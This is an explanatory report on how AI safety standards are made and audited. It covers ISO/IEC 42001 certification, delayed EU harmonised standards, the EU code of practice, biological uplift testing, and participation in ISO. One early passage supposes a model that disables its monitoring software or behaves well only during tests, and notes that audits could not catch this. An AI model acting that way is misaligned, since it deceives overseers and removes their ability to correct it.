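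The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor typically spends one or two days checking whether the company has designed suitable procedures. The certification company LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* lists what its auditors usually review, including the policy, the risk assessment, the choice of controls and the division of responsibilities. In stage 2, the auditor spends one to three weeks interviewing staff and looking for evidence that they follow the procedures, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return every year for about a third of the original time and often check only a sample, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

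Suppose the company has listed biological weapons among its risks and decided that the chatbot must not help a beginner more than a search engine would. The auditor can check that a manager is responsible for this risk, that staff tested the chatbot before release, and that the company acted on the results. But the auditor does not repeat the test or judge whether it was hard enough, so a rival with a much weaker limit could get the same certificate. If a company left weapons off its list, the auditor might ask why, but the standard has no list of catastrophic risks that every developer must assess.

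The same problem arises with a model that might act against its operators, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it. An auditor can confirm that the company has a monitoring procedure, but not that the procedure would catch a model that behaves well only during tests. A developer may also release several models between annual audits.

The certificate does provide some evidence about the company. A developer should find it harder to pass if nobody is responsible for dangerous abilities or if managers ignore test results. The Cloud Security Alliance says developers of frontier models are among those adopting the standard. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

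### The case for standards bodies, and its limit

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argued that people worried about advanced AI should work through ISO and similar bodies instead of designing a new institution. One reason was that experts have more influence there than in a legislature, because anyone who wants to change a draft has to give technical reasons. Another was that standards could build trust between rivals, since a laboratory that publicly commits to one reveals something about its safety practices without revealing its research. Trade rules, government purchasing and regulation could then spread the standard worldwide.

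Cihon distinguished two kinds of standard, which correspond to the two games described earlier. "Network" standards, such as Wi-Fi, spread without enforcement. "Enforced" standards, which include most safety rules, need someone to reward compliance or punish noncompliance. Cihon gave the environmental management standard ISO 14001 as an encouraging example. Companies paid for certification, sometimes more than $100,000 per facility, partly to improve their reputation with regulators. He added that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

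Cihon also saw that market pressure to adopt a safety standard weakens the further an activity is from an ordinary sale, a limit that matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. He therefore thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community.

ISO/IEC 42001 fits this prediction fairly well. A business that buys a chatbot can ask for a certificate covering it. Nobody buys a training experiment, or a model that a company uses only internally, so there is no customer to ask how safely the company runs it. But thieves could steal such a model, or it could act against its operators, before the company sold anything. Pressure for rules at that stage has to come from governments, investors, insurers or the developers themselves.

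### Can a committee settle questions of value?

Later critics doubt that consensus bodies are suited to the task at all. Schiff, whose chapter draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards, makes three criticisms that bear on safety:

- AI changes faster than committees can reach agreement and revise their texts.
- Concepts such as fairness are political as well as technical, so a committee that reduces them to a measurement can hide a real disagreement.
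- Legislators hand difficult choices to bodies that are fairly opaque, that industry sometimes captures, and that voters cannot remove.

Schiff still sees a role for standards, because research on making AI safe and fair may take decades to mature and people already use AI widely. He proposes "living" standards that committees update regularly, taskforces that can respond quickly to new developments, independent accreditation of auditors, and a larger role for the people whom AI affects. Cihon had partly anticipated the point about values. He argued that standards bodies are experienced at resolving disputes between experts and can help decide which research is mature enough to standardise. But he accepted that technical arguments can support several versions of a standard, each with different winners and losers.

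These replies address the complaint about speed better than the one about values. Suppose experts agreed that releasing a certain model added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deliberate epidemic. They could still disagree about whether its medical benefits justified the release, and revising the standard more often would not settle that. Committees usually avoid such questions by letting each company choose its own limit. This makes agreement possible, but the standard then doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision that matters most to everyone else.

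### The European standards and their delay

The EU AI Act gives standards a larger legal role than ISO can, because a high-risk AI system that meets harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they had set up in 2021. JTC 21 missed the deadline, and the Commission's new request in 2025 moved it to August 2026.

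In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the public enquiry, it would skip the usual final vote, and any comments would wait for the next edition. A country that approved a draft while asking for a correction could therefore get a standard with the mistake still in it. Supporters said the enquiry kept the process open. The law firm CMS reports that critics, including some of the drafters, thought the shortcuts weakened consensus and could seriously harm standardisation.

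Despite these measures, most of the work has missed the new deadline. The table shows the status of the main texts in early December 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2025 |
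| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity under the AI Act | Draft, forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management under the AI Act | Draft, forecast for March 2027 |

EN 18286 was the first standard finished in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A standard gains legal effect only after the European Commission checks that it reflects the law and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates this step for EN 18286 to 14 October 2026.

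The missing standards also delayed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from August 2026. It cites the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

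iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date for the risk standard. If the Commission then took about three months to cite it, as it did for EN 18286, companies would still have only about five months to apply it before the first duties began.

The draft risk standard would cover harm to people more directly than the ISO guidance. ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, whereas CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is not meant for risks to the organisation itself. But the draft leaves providers to make the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

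None of these European standards is written for the risks of frontier models. The Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, and the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The duties in that chapter began to apply in August 2025, and the postponement did not affect them. For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice.

### A code of practice instead of a standard

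The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. They revised it over nine months, after several rounds of comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, by comparison, took more than four years. National standards bodies did not have to vote on the code, although the Commission and a board of national representatives later judged it adequate.

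The code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's chairs assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

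A company that signs the chapter commits to these steps before it releases such a model:

1. It identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation, as the US research centre CSET explains.
2. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
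3. It compares the results with measurable risk levels that it has defined in advance by what a model can do. For the four compulsory risks, at least one level must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company also adds a safety margin, for example because testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do.
4. It proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

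The chatbot company in the earlier example therefore could not leave weapons off its list. It would also have to send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, before release. After release, it would have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model was similar to or safer than one already assessed. It could not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

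The code's rule on whether a company may proceed also covers developing and using a model, where Cihon expected market pressure to be weaker than in sales. Companies must run lighter tests during development as well. However, the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, so the code is less useful against a company that keeps its strongest model entirely in-house.

Its main weakness, which the ISO standards share, is that companies define the risk levels and the safety margin themselves, and much depends on words such as "appropriate". Unlike under the ISO standards, a regulator sees the companies' reasoning, because signatories must give the AI Office their full, unredacted safety framework. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the underlying law. The chairs thought the office needed many more staff and recommended 100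 for its AI safety unit.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, but they must still show in another way that the models they offer in the EU comply with the AI Act.

Signing the code provides less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. A company can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the 2026 regulation confirms that codes, unlike harmonised standards, do not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission decided to test the code in practice first, which could mean no standards for these models until at least 2030, according to the MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025). The code is in effect a pilot norm, and its chairs hope it will be a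 starting point for global standards.

### Making biological tests comparable

Experience with the code has shown that a later standard would need to make evaluations of biological risk easier to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that comparison is difficult because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The regulator may therefore be unable to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another or was just tested differently.

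The reported benefit of an AI model depends on the baseline. Suppose beginners complete 10 per cent of a laboratory task with no help, 20 per cent with a search engine and 30 per cent with an AI model. One developer compares the model with no help and reports that it triples performance. Another compares the same model with the search engine and reports a 50 per cent improvement. If they also chose different tasks, or if one tested trained biologists instead of beginners, nobody could convert one result into the other.

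A testing standard could specify the baseline, the participants' level of training and the kind of task. It could also require developers to report how hard testers tried to get dangerous help from the model, since a low score may only mean that the testers gave up early. The test questions would have to stay secret, because publishing them could help an attacker and developers could train their models to do well on them.

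GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting *uplift*, the amount by which a model improves someone's ability to do harm. Three of its other priorities concern gaps that a common score would not close:

- **Trusted access.** Most evaluations cover the version that a developer offers to the public. Developers also give selected customers access on different terms, which can change the biological risk.
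- **Safeguards.** Developers should report how well their protections work when someone tries to get around them. A model with dangerous knowledge and strong safeguards poses a different risk from one that lacks the knowledge.
- **Named responses.** Each capability threshold should have a specified response. Otherwise a developer can report that a model has crossed a line without anyone knowing what will happen next.

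The last priority is monitoring after release, with a set procedure for escalating problems and reporting incidents, because the regulator can see little of how developers handle new findings.

Named responses would be the hardest of these proposals to standardise, because experts can agree on how to measure uplift much more easily than on how much uplift should stop a release. NIST's pass marks for DNA screening show that a public body can set a numerical limit, but measuring an AI model's contribution to an attack is much less certain. A mistaken limit could block useful medical research or let a dangerous model through.

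The AI Office could recommend a common reporting format in guidance, or add one to a revised code, without waiting for that decision or for a formal standard. The code also lets companies rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so if ISO later published a suitable test method, developers could use it in Europe without a change in the law.

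## Which national and company AI safety practices are becoming international standards?

Britain's code on AI cyber security has gone further toward becoming an international standard than any other national or company practice on AI safety, and it became a European standard in December 2025. Singapore's methods for testing chatbots and the large AI companies' safety frameworks have reached standards committees, but neither has led to a published standard yet. A network of government AI institutes has issued guidance on testing models, but this guidance is not a standard.

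Publishing a practice as an international standard is a modest success on its own, because the standard may commit nobody to much, as with ISO's standard on laboratory biorisk. To spread the practice successfully, the standard would also have to keep its main requirements, and laws or contracts would have to require organisations outside the original country or company to meet them.

### Britain's code for connected devices

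In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code on the security of consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras and baby monitors. Two years earlier, attackers had taken over hundreds of thousands of devices, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to knock large websites offline. The first of the code's 13 guidelines was to stop using default passwords.

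Britain took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of the three bodies that write European standards. Unlike ISO, ETSI lets companies and ministries join directly. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

The password rule is a clear case of a national practice spreading abroad. The British government's code advised manufacturers to give every device a unique password, and the European standard kept that rule but also allows a password that the user chooses. A British law in force since April 2024 makes the standard's version compulsory for devices sold in the UK, and Singapore uses the European standard in its security labels for consumer devices.

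### The same route for AI

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) became a European standard on 8 December 2025. It began as security guidelines that the British and US cyber agencies published in November 2023. The British science ministry, DSIT, based a voluntary code on those guidelines and asked for comments in 2024. DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* already included a plan to take the code to a global standards body.

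The consultation showed that organisations wanted more help putting the code into practice. The ministry therefore commissioned an implementation guide from a security architect and decided to submit both texts to ETSI, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The ministry published the code and guide on 31 January 2025, Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025) reports. ETSI completed a 15-page technical specification on 15 April. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the specification looked at first glance just like the British code, but ETSI did not mention Britain's part in it.

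National standards bodies then voted on turning the specification into a European standard, a process Hall describes in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard in their own countries and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The AI code took just over ten months to become a European standard, half as long as the device code took.

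Britain had supplied a complete text on a subject where cyber agencies in many countries already agreed. Losing credit for the text may have helped, since the dispute over the Tianjin guidelines was partly about which country would get credit. Britain also gave up some control by promising to change its own code to match whatever ETSI produced. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said the update was expected soon.

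The ETSI standard has 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models and data. They cover attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data, rather than harm that a working model could help someone commit. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework and the G7's Hiroshima code appear only in a list of background documents that "are not required for conformance".

It is too early to tell whether organisations outside Britain will have to follow EN 304 223. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate cybersecurity standard for the EU AI Act, so any requirement to follow EN 304 223 would have to come from elsewhere. Hall suggests that buyers could refer to it in their requirements for suppliers.

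### Singapore's tests for generative AI

In 2022 Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched AI Verify, a toolkit for companies to test their AI for qualities such as fairness and robustness. It worked on models that classify data or predict a number, but not on chatbots. IMDA later wrote a starter kit for testing products that use language models. In 2025 it paired testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI. The participants found that ready-made test questions rarely suited a particular product, and that people had to check the results when one AI model graded another's answers.

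Singapore then took this work to SC 42, ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee, as ISO/IEC 42119-8. The project covers two ways of testing generative AI, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). In *benchmarking*, testers ask a system a fixed set of questions and score the answers. In *red teaming*, people or software try to make the system misbehave. SC 42 was due to discuss the project in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, at a meeting for more than 250 experts. Singapore also arranged training in AI standards for its South-East Asian neighbours, and ISO ran a workshop there for standards bodies and officials from 15 countries.

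A common testing method would help because small choices can change a result a great deal. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5 per cent of its answers to a question. A tester who asks once has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If the answers are independent, a tester who asks ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The two testers could report different results for the same product even though both tested it honestly. A standard could set the number of attempts.

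42119-8 was still a project when Singapore's press release called it a new international standard. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives its full designation as "ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8", where "AWI" means the committee has approved the work and "TS" means the result will be a technical specification.

How much of Singapore's procedure survives will depend on the drafting. The project would succeed as an export if regulators or customers abroad required tests that followed the specification. A specification that only described several acceptable methods would do much less to make results comparable.

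### From company frameworks to an American project

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to what its models could do. Other developers followed with what they call frontier safety frameworks. A typical framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists 12 frameworks, including ones from G42 in the United Arab Emirates and NAVER in South Korea. Only three had been published before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks.

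Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have since argued that ordinary AI standards do not fit this work. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum told NIST, the US standards agency, that the frameworks often involve much more sophisticated threat modelling, which analyses how someone could use a model to cause harm. It asked NIST to make clearer, in a planned standard on testing, how difficult such risks are to specify.

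A month later *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared the frameworks with international standards on risk management and looked for ways each could strengthen the other. Its contributors included people from universities, safety groups and the Standards Council of Canada, so people outside the companies were interested in the idea too.

On 16 June 2026 ANSI, the American national standards body, invited people to help write INCITS 594202x, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS is an ANSI-accredited committee that writes information technology standards. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project will cover the whole risk management process, including the risk that AI could help create advanced cybersecurity or biological threats. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project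 in the announcement.

INCITS 594202x is an early-stage US project and would not automatically become an international standard. But it could reach ISO in few steps, because INCITS also prepares the US position for SC 42. The United States could propose an ordinary ISO project based on the American draft. Alternatively, INCITS could finish its standard first and the United States could submit it through ISO's new adoption process, which is much faster.

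The faster route is riskier because it leaves little room for changes to the draft. If 30 countries cast votes at the enquiry stage, eight votes against would defeat the draft. European members alone could cast eight, and they may see little need for the text if it differs from the EU's code of practice, which already includes many of the same steps for developers. The slower route would let other countries change the draft, so it probably has a better chance of producing a standard they use.

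An ISO standard based on companies' safety frameworks would mainly need to preserve the link between a dangerous ability and a required response. It would not need to copy every company's limits. A standard that required developers only to have a framework would add little to ISO/IEC 42001.

### The network of government institutes

In November 2024 the government institutes that test advanced AI formed a network, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that the network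 aims to develop internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The United Kingdom coordinates the network.

The institutes ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the later ones covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and performance in different languages. The exercises were meant to improve the testing methods as much as to assess the models.

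The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, Britain's member of the network. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers choosing a benchmark, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs. It builds on an earlier NIST document.

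No public evidence shows that any of the network's methods has entered a published international standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) described the institutes' involvement in standards work as "fairly limited". The institutes have since moved closer to that work. Singapore, a member of the network, has brought a testing project to SC 42, and the network now lists standards bodies among the groups it needs to coordinate with.

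Secrecy will make some methods hard to adopt internationally. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons. A standard could therefore specify how to run a dangerous-knowledge test without publishing the questions. Two laboratories might follow it exactly and still get different results because one used harder questions.

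| Practice | Who tried it first | Formal body | Published standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of connected devices | British government, 2018 | ETSI | EN 303 645, 2020 | British law enforces parts of it |
| AI cyber security | British government, 2025 | ETSI | EN 304 223, 2025 | In force as a voluntary European standard |
| Testing of generative AI | Singapore, from 2022 | ISO/IEC SC 42 | None | Approved project for a technical specification |
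| Frontier safety frameworks | AI companies, from 2023 | INCITS, in the United States | None | National project |
| Joint evaluation methods | Government institutes, from 2024 | None | None | Guidance for evaluators |

### Three political initiatives in November 2026

On 9 November, a meeting hosted by President Macron produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards". Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

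The list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security was still changing when governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. The Dutch and French copies also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but Canada's omits the word.

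*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The text sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four parts: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage risk, and AI serves the public good. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). These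 will be proposals that a standards body would still have to take up.

The compact faces opposition from the United States, the current G20 host. In September a White House official said the country would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Using existing standards bodies could make that easier, because both countries already take part in SC 42 and nobody would have to set up a new regulator.

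UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the most ambitious timetable. On 23 November he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

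Guterres cannot impose the deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica (2026). His successor would have to persuade governments to meet it.

### Do political texts feed standards work or replace it?

Political texts have indirectly helped standards work before, when companies and organizations turned general promises into documents that others could compare and revise. The promises made in Seoul led more companies to publish safety frameworks, which gave INCITS material to work from. The G7's Hiroshima code led to the OECD's reporting framework.

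The Paris Call could work the same way. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would give a committee examples to compare. But the text names the institutes' network rather than a standards body, and refers to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Each country could therefore recognise a different standard and still keep its promise.

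Declarations can also take the place of standards work if leaders treat signing as the achievement. Governments have a limited number of AI specialists, and negotiating general principles leaves them less time to draft tests. There is little evidence yet that the November initiatives have had this effect. The AI Security Institute was planning technical work before Burnham's proposal. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute said it wanted to develop practices with industry that "could later inform formal technical standards", and it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

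Governments could also set a limit on risk themselves, which technical committees avoid doing, and ask a standards body to write the test for it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that a small group of like-minded countries would be well suited to setting safety thresholds, because it has the expertise and could act quickly, although other countries might not accept the thresholds as legitimate. It suggests a less divisive subject, such as incident response plans, for a text agreed between the United States and China.

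None of the November initiatives has set such a limit. They create political demand for common tests but do not supply a draft standard. Britain's device code spread because officials took a complete text to ETSI and worked on it through two rounds of drafting. The Paris signatories could likewise propose a format for test results to SC 42, where they could build on Singapore's existing project.

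## Who writes the standards, and who is left out?

Company employees from rich countries do most of the work of writing ISO standards. China is the main newcomer, and it now leads more ISO committees and working groups than Japan, France or the United Kingdom. The rules also let poorer countries, consumer groups and trade unions take part, but few have the money, time and technical staff to do so.

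### Who leads the committees

A country can lead at ISO by running a committee's secretariat or supplying the convenor of a working group. ISO (2024) counted these posts at the end of 2023.

| Country | Secretariats | Convenors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 416 | 509 |
| Germany | 133 | 367 | 500 |
| China | 81 | 292 | 373 |
| Japan | 81 | 228 | 309 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 229 | 304 |
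| France | 82 | 220 | 302 |
| All other members | 224 | 751 | 975 |

The six countries named held 70 per cent of the posts. African countries held 14 secretariats, 11 of them South Africa's. India had only 29 posts of either kind, although it ranks third in the world for science and engineering research papers, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024). The University of Oslo's *StanDat Codebook* notes that the country that proposes a new committee usually gets its secretariat. Countries that enter a field early therefore have an advantage here too.

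### Who sends experts

The World Bank and ISO surveyed 116 national standards bodies in 2025. The table gives averages from the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, with medians in brackets.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC committees joined, 2024 | 20 (3) | 228 (70) |
| Delegates sent to ISO committees' plenary meetings, 2024 | 9 (1) | 525 (58) |
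| Delegates from the private sector | 20% | 57% |
| Delegates from the national standards body's own staff | 49% | 13% |

A few very active countries pull the averages well above the medians. The typical low-income country sent one person. The real gap may be wider, since only 13 of the 24 low-income members replied and the least active members were probably the least likely to reply.

Industry has a larger share in information technology, the field that includes AI, where it supplies 69 per cent of ISO committee members. Universities and governments supply another 26 per cent, which leaves less than 5 per cent for everyone else, including unions and consumer groups. Industry's share is 63 per cent in health, medicine and laboratory equipment, the sector closest to dual-use biology. Low-income countries make up 1.4 per cent of the countries on information technology committees, compared with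 13 per cent in food and agriculture.

ISO does not publish a breakdown of experts by employer for SC 42, its AI subcommittee. EnterpriseSG expected more than 35 national bodies at SC 42's April 2026 meeting. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have category A liaison status, which does not include a vote. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civil liberties, can join only one working group. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed two African countries, Nigeria and South Africa, and no low-income countries for its May 2026 plenary.

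The biotechnology committee has a narrower membership. None of the 18 liaison organisations ISO lists for it represents consumers, workers or biosecurity specialists. IBBIS, which is trying to strengthen the standard on DNA screening, is not among them, so its experts would have to take part through a national standards body. The American group that contributes to the committee was also mostly industrial when NIST last listed its members, in *Annex H. US TAG to ISO/TC276 Biotechnology Participating Organizations* (2017). Ten of the first 14 organisations in the alphabetical list were producers, such as Bayer and Beckman Coulter.

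Counting countries can also overstate how many separate interests a committee contains. Barrett notes that a multinational company with offices in several countries could pay for its own employees to sit in several national delegations. These employees might give honest technical advice, but outsiders would not know that they shared an employer. The large AI developers all have staff in several of the countries that vote in SC 42.

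### What keeps people out

An employer that sends an expert to ISO has to pay for travel and give up some of the expert's working time, often for several years. A company can justify this if the standard will affect its products, but a university or charity gets no such return. Requests from industry are the main reason national bodies in high-income countries join a committee, while those in low-income countries join mainly because of a national strategy or a government decision. Proposals from civil society mattered to 29 per cent of the surveyed bodies in high-income countries and to none in low-income countries.

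Membership itself costs money. ISO collected 22.6 million Swiss francs in membership fees in 2024, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*, or about 130,000 francs per member on average. Countries can pay less for a membership with fewer rights. The World Bank counts 43 such members, none of which has a say in how ISO is run.

Cheaper access would probably not be enough to broaden participation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is open to anyone and makes its decisions by email, but 80 per cent of its participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America, and 85 per cent were men. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on the work, and the IETF estimates that people need 15 to 20 years to feel they understand its processes well. People whose employers do not pay for those hours are unlikely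 to stay that long.

### Paying to read the rules

The ISO standard on synthetic DNA costs 159 Swiss francs for 29 pages. A DNA manufacturer can easily afford that, but the price is a bigger obstacle for a student, a journalist or a small campaign group that wants to check its provisions on screening. Standards also often refer to other standards that must be bought separately, which can add to the expense.

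ISO depends on these sales. In 2024, its own net sales and the royalties from members that sell its standards brought in 22 million francs, or 44 per cent of its revenue. In *Small Yards, Big Tents*, Kerry (2024) suggests offering read-only copies of standards that matter to the public, which would include many on AI. Companies would still have a reason to buy a copy they could store and share.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in seeing the law outweighed the commercial interests. The court did not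 abolish copyright in standards or order standards bodies to put them all online.

The ruling should help anyone who wants to read harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. It does not cover ISO/IEC 42001 or the DNA standard, which are not harmonised under EU law. ISO and IEC went to court later in 2024 to challenge the Commission's release of European standards that contain their texts.

### Is China's growing role a threat?

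Barrett found that China held 21 leadership posts at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023. In 2024 it was a participating member of 763 committees and subcommittees, up from 465 two decades earlier and more than any major Western country. But OECD members still held 84 per cent of the leadership posts, and China had fewer posts than its patents and research papers would predict. State subsidies may have inflated both counts.

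The Chinese state supports this work directly. Barrett reports tax credits and subsidies for companies based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit. In April 2026 a state institute brought together more than 30 senior people from research institutes and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba to discuss international AI standards, and officials from three government departments attended, according to *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

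Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, calls China's approach to standards a wake-up call for Europe. It says China combines industrial policy with standards diplomacy, seeks leadership posts, hosts meetings and arrives early with complete technical proposals, all within the formal rules. Delegates who depend on state support may vote for what their government wants rather than for the best design. In 2019 Huawei led a proposal at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to replace the internet's basic protocol with a redesign called "New IP". Critics feared it would make the internet less open. The proposal failed because it lacked technical detail and met political resistance.

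Kerry argues against alarm. Western governments had long urged China to join international standards work instead of imposing its own national standards. People who have worked with Chinese delegates say that they are often constructive and that committees have mostly weeded out weak proposals. A study for the US government reached a similar conclusion about ISO and IEC. American companies consulted for it in 2022 said that the rules were robust and that Chinese state-backed participants had gained little effective influence, despite submitting more proposals.

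The record at the ITU is more worrying. Chinese companies' share of contributions to its telecommunications standards rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021. Participants complained that dozens of low-quality proposals were swamping committees. Barrett attributes the difference to the ITU's weaker procedures, which suggests that a body's rules affect the outcome more than the number of Chinese delegates does.

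Much of what worries Clingendael is also ordinary good practice. Britain took a complete text on AI security to ETSI, and Singapore promoted its own testing project while hosting the AI subcommittee's meeting. Barrett and Kerry both want the US government to confirm that companies can claim research tax credits for standards work, which resembles one of the Chinese practices that critics object to. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether Chinese experts are free to disagree with their government in a committee, because ISO does not publish votes or the number of proposals from each country.

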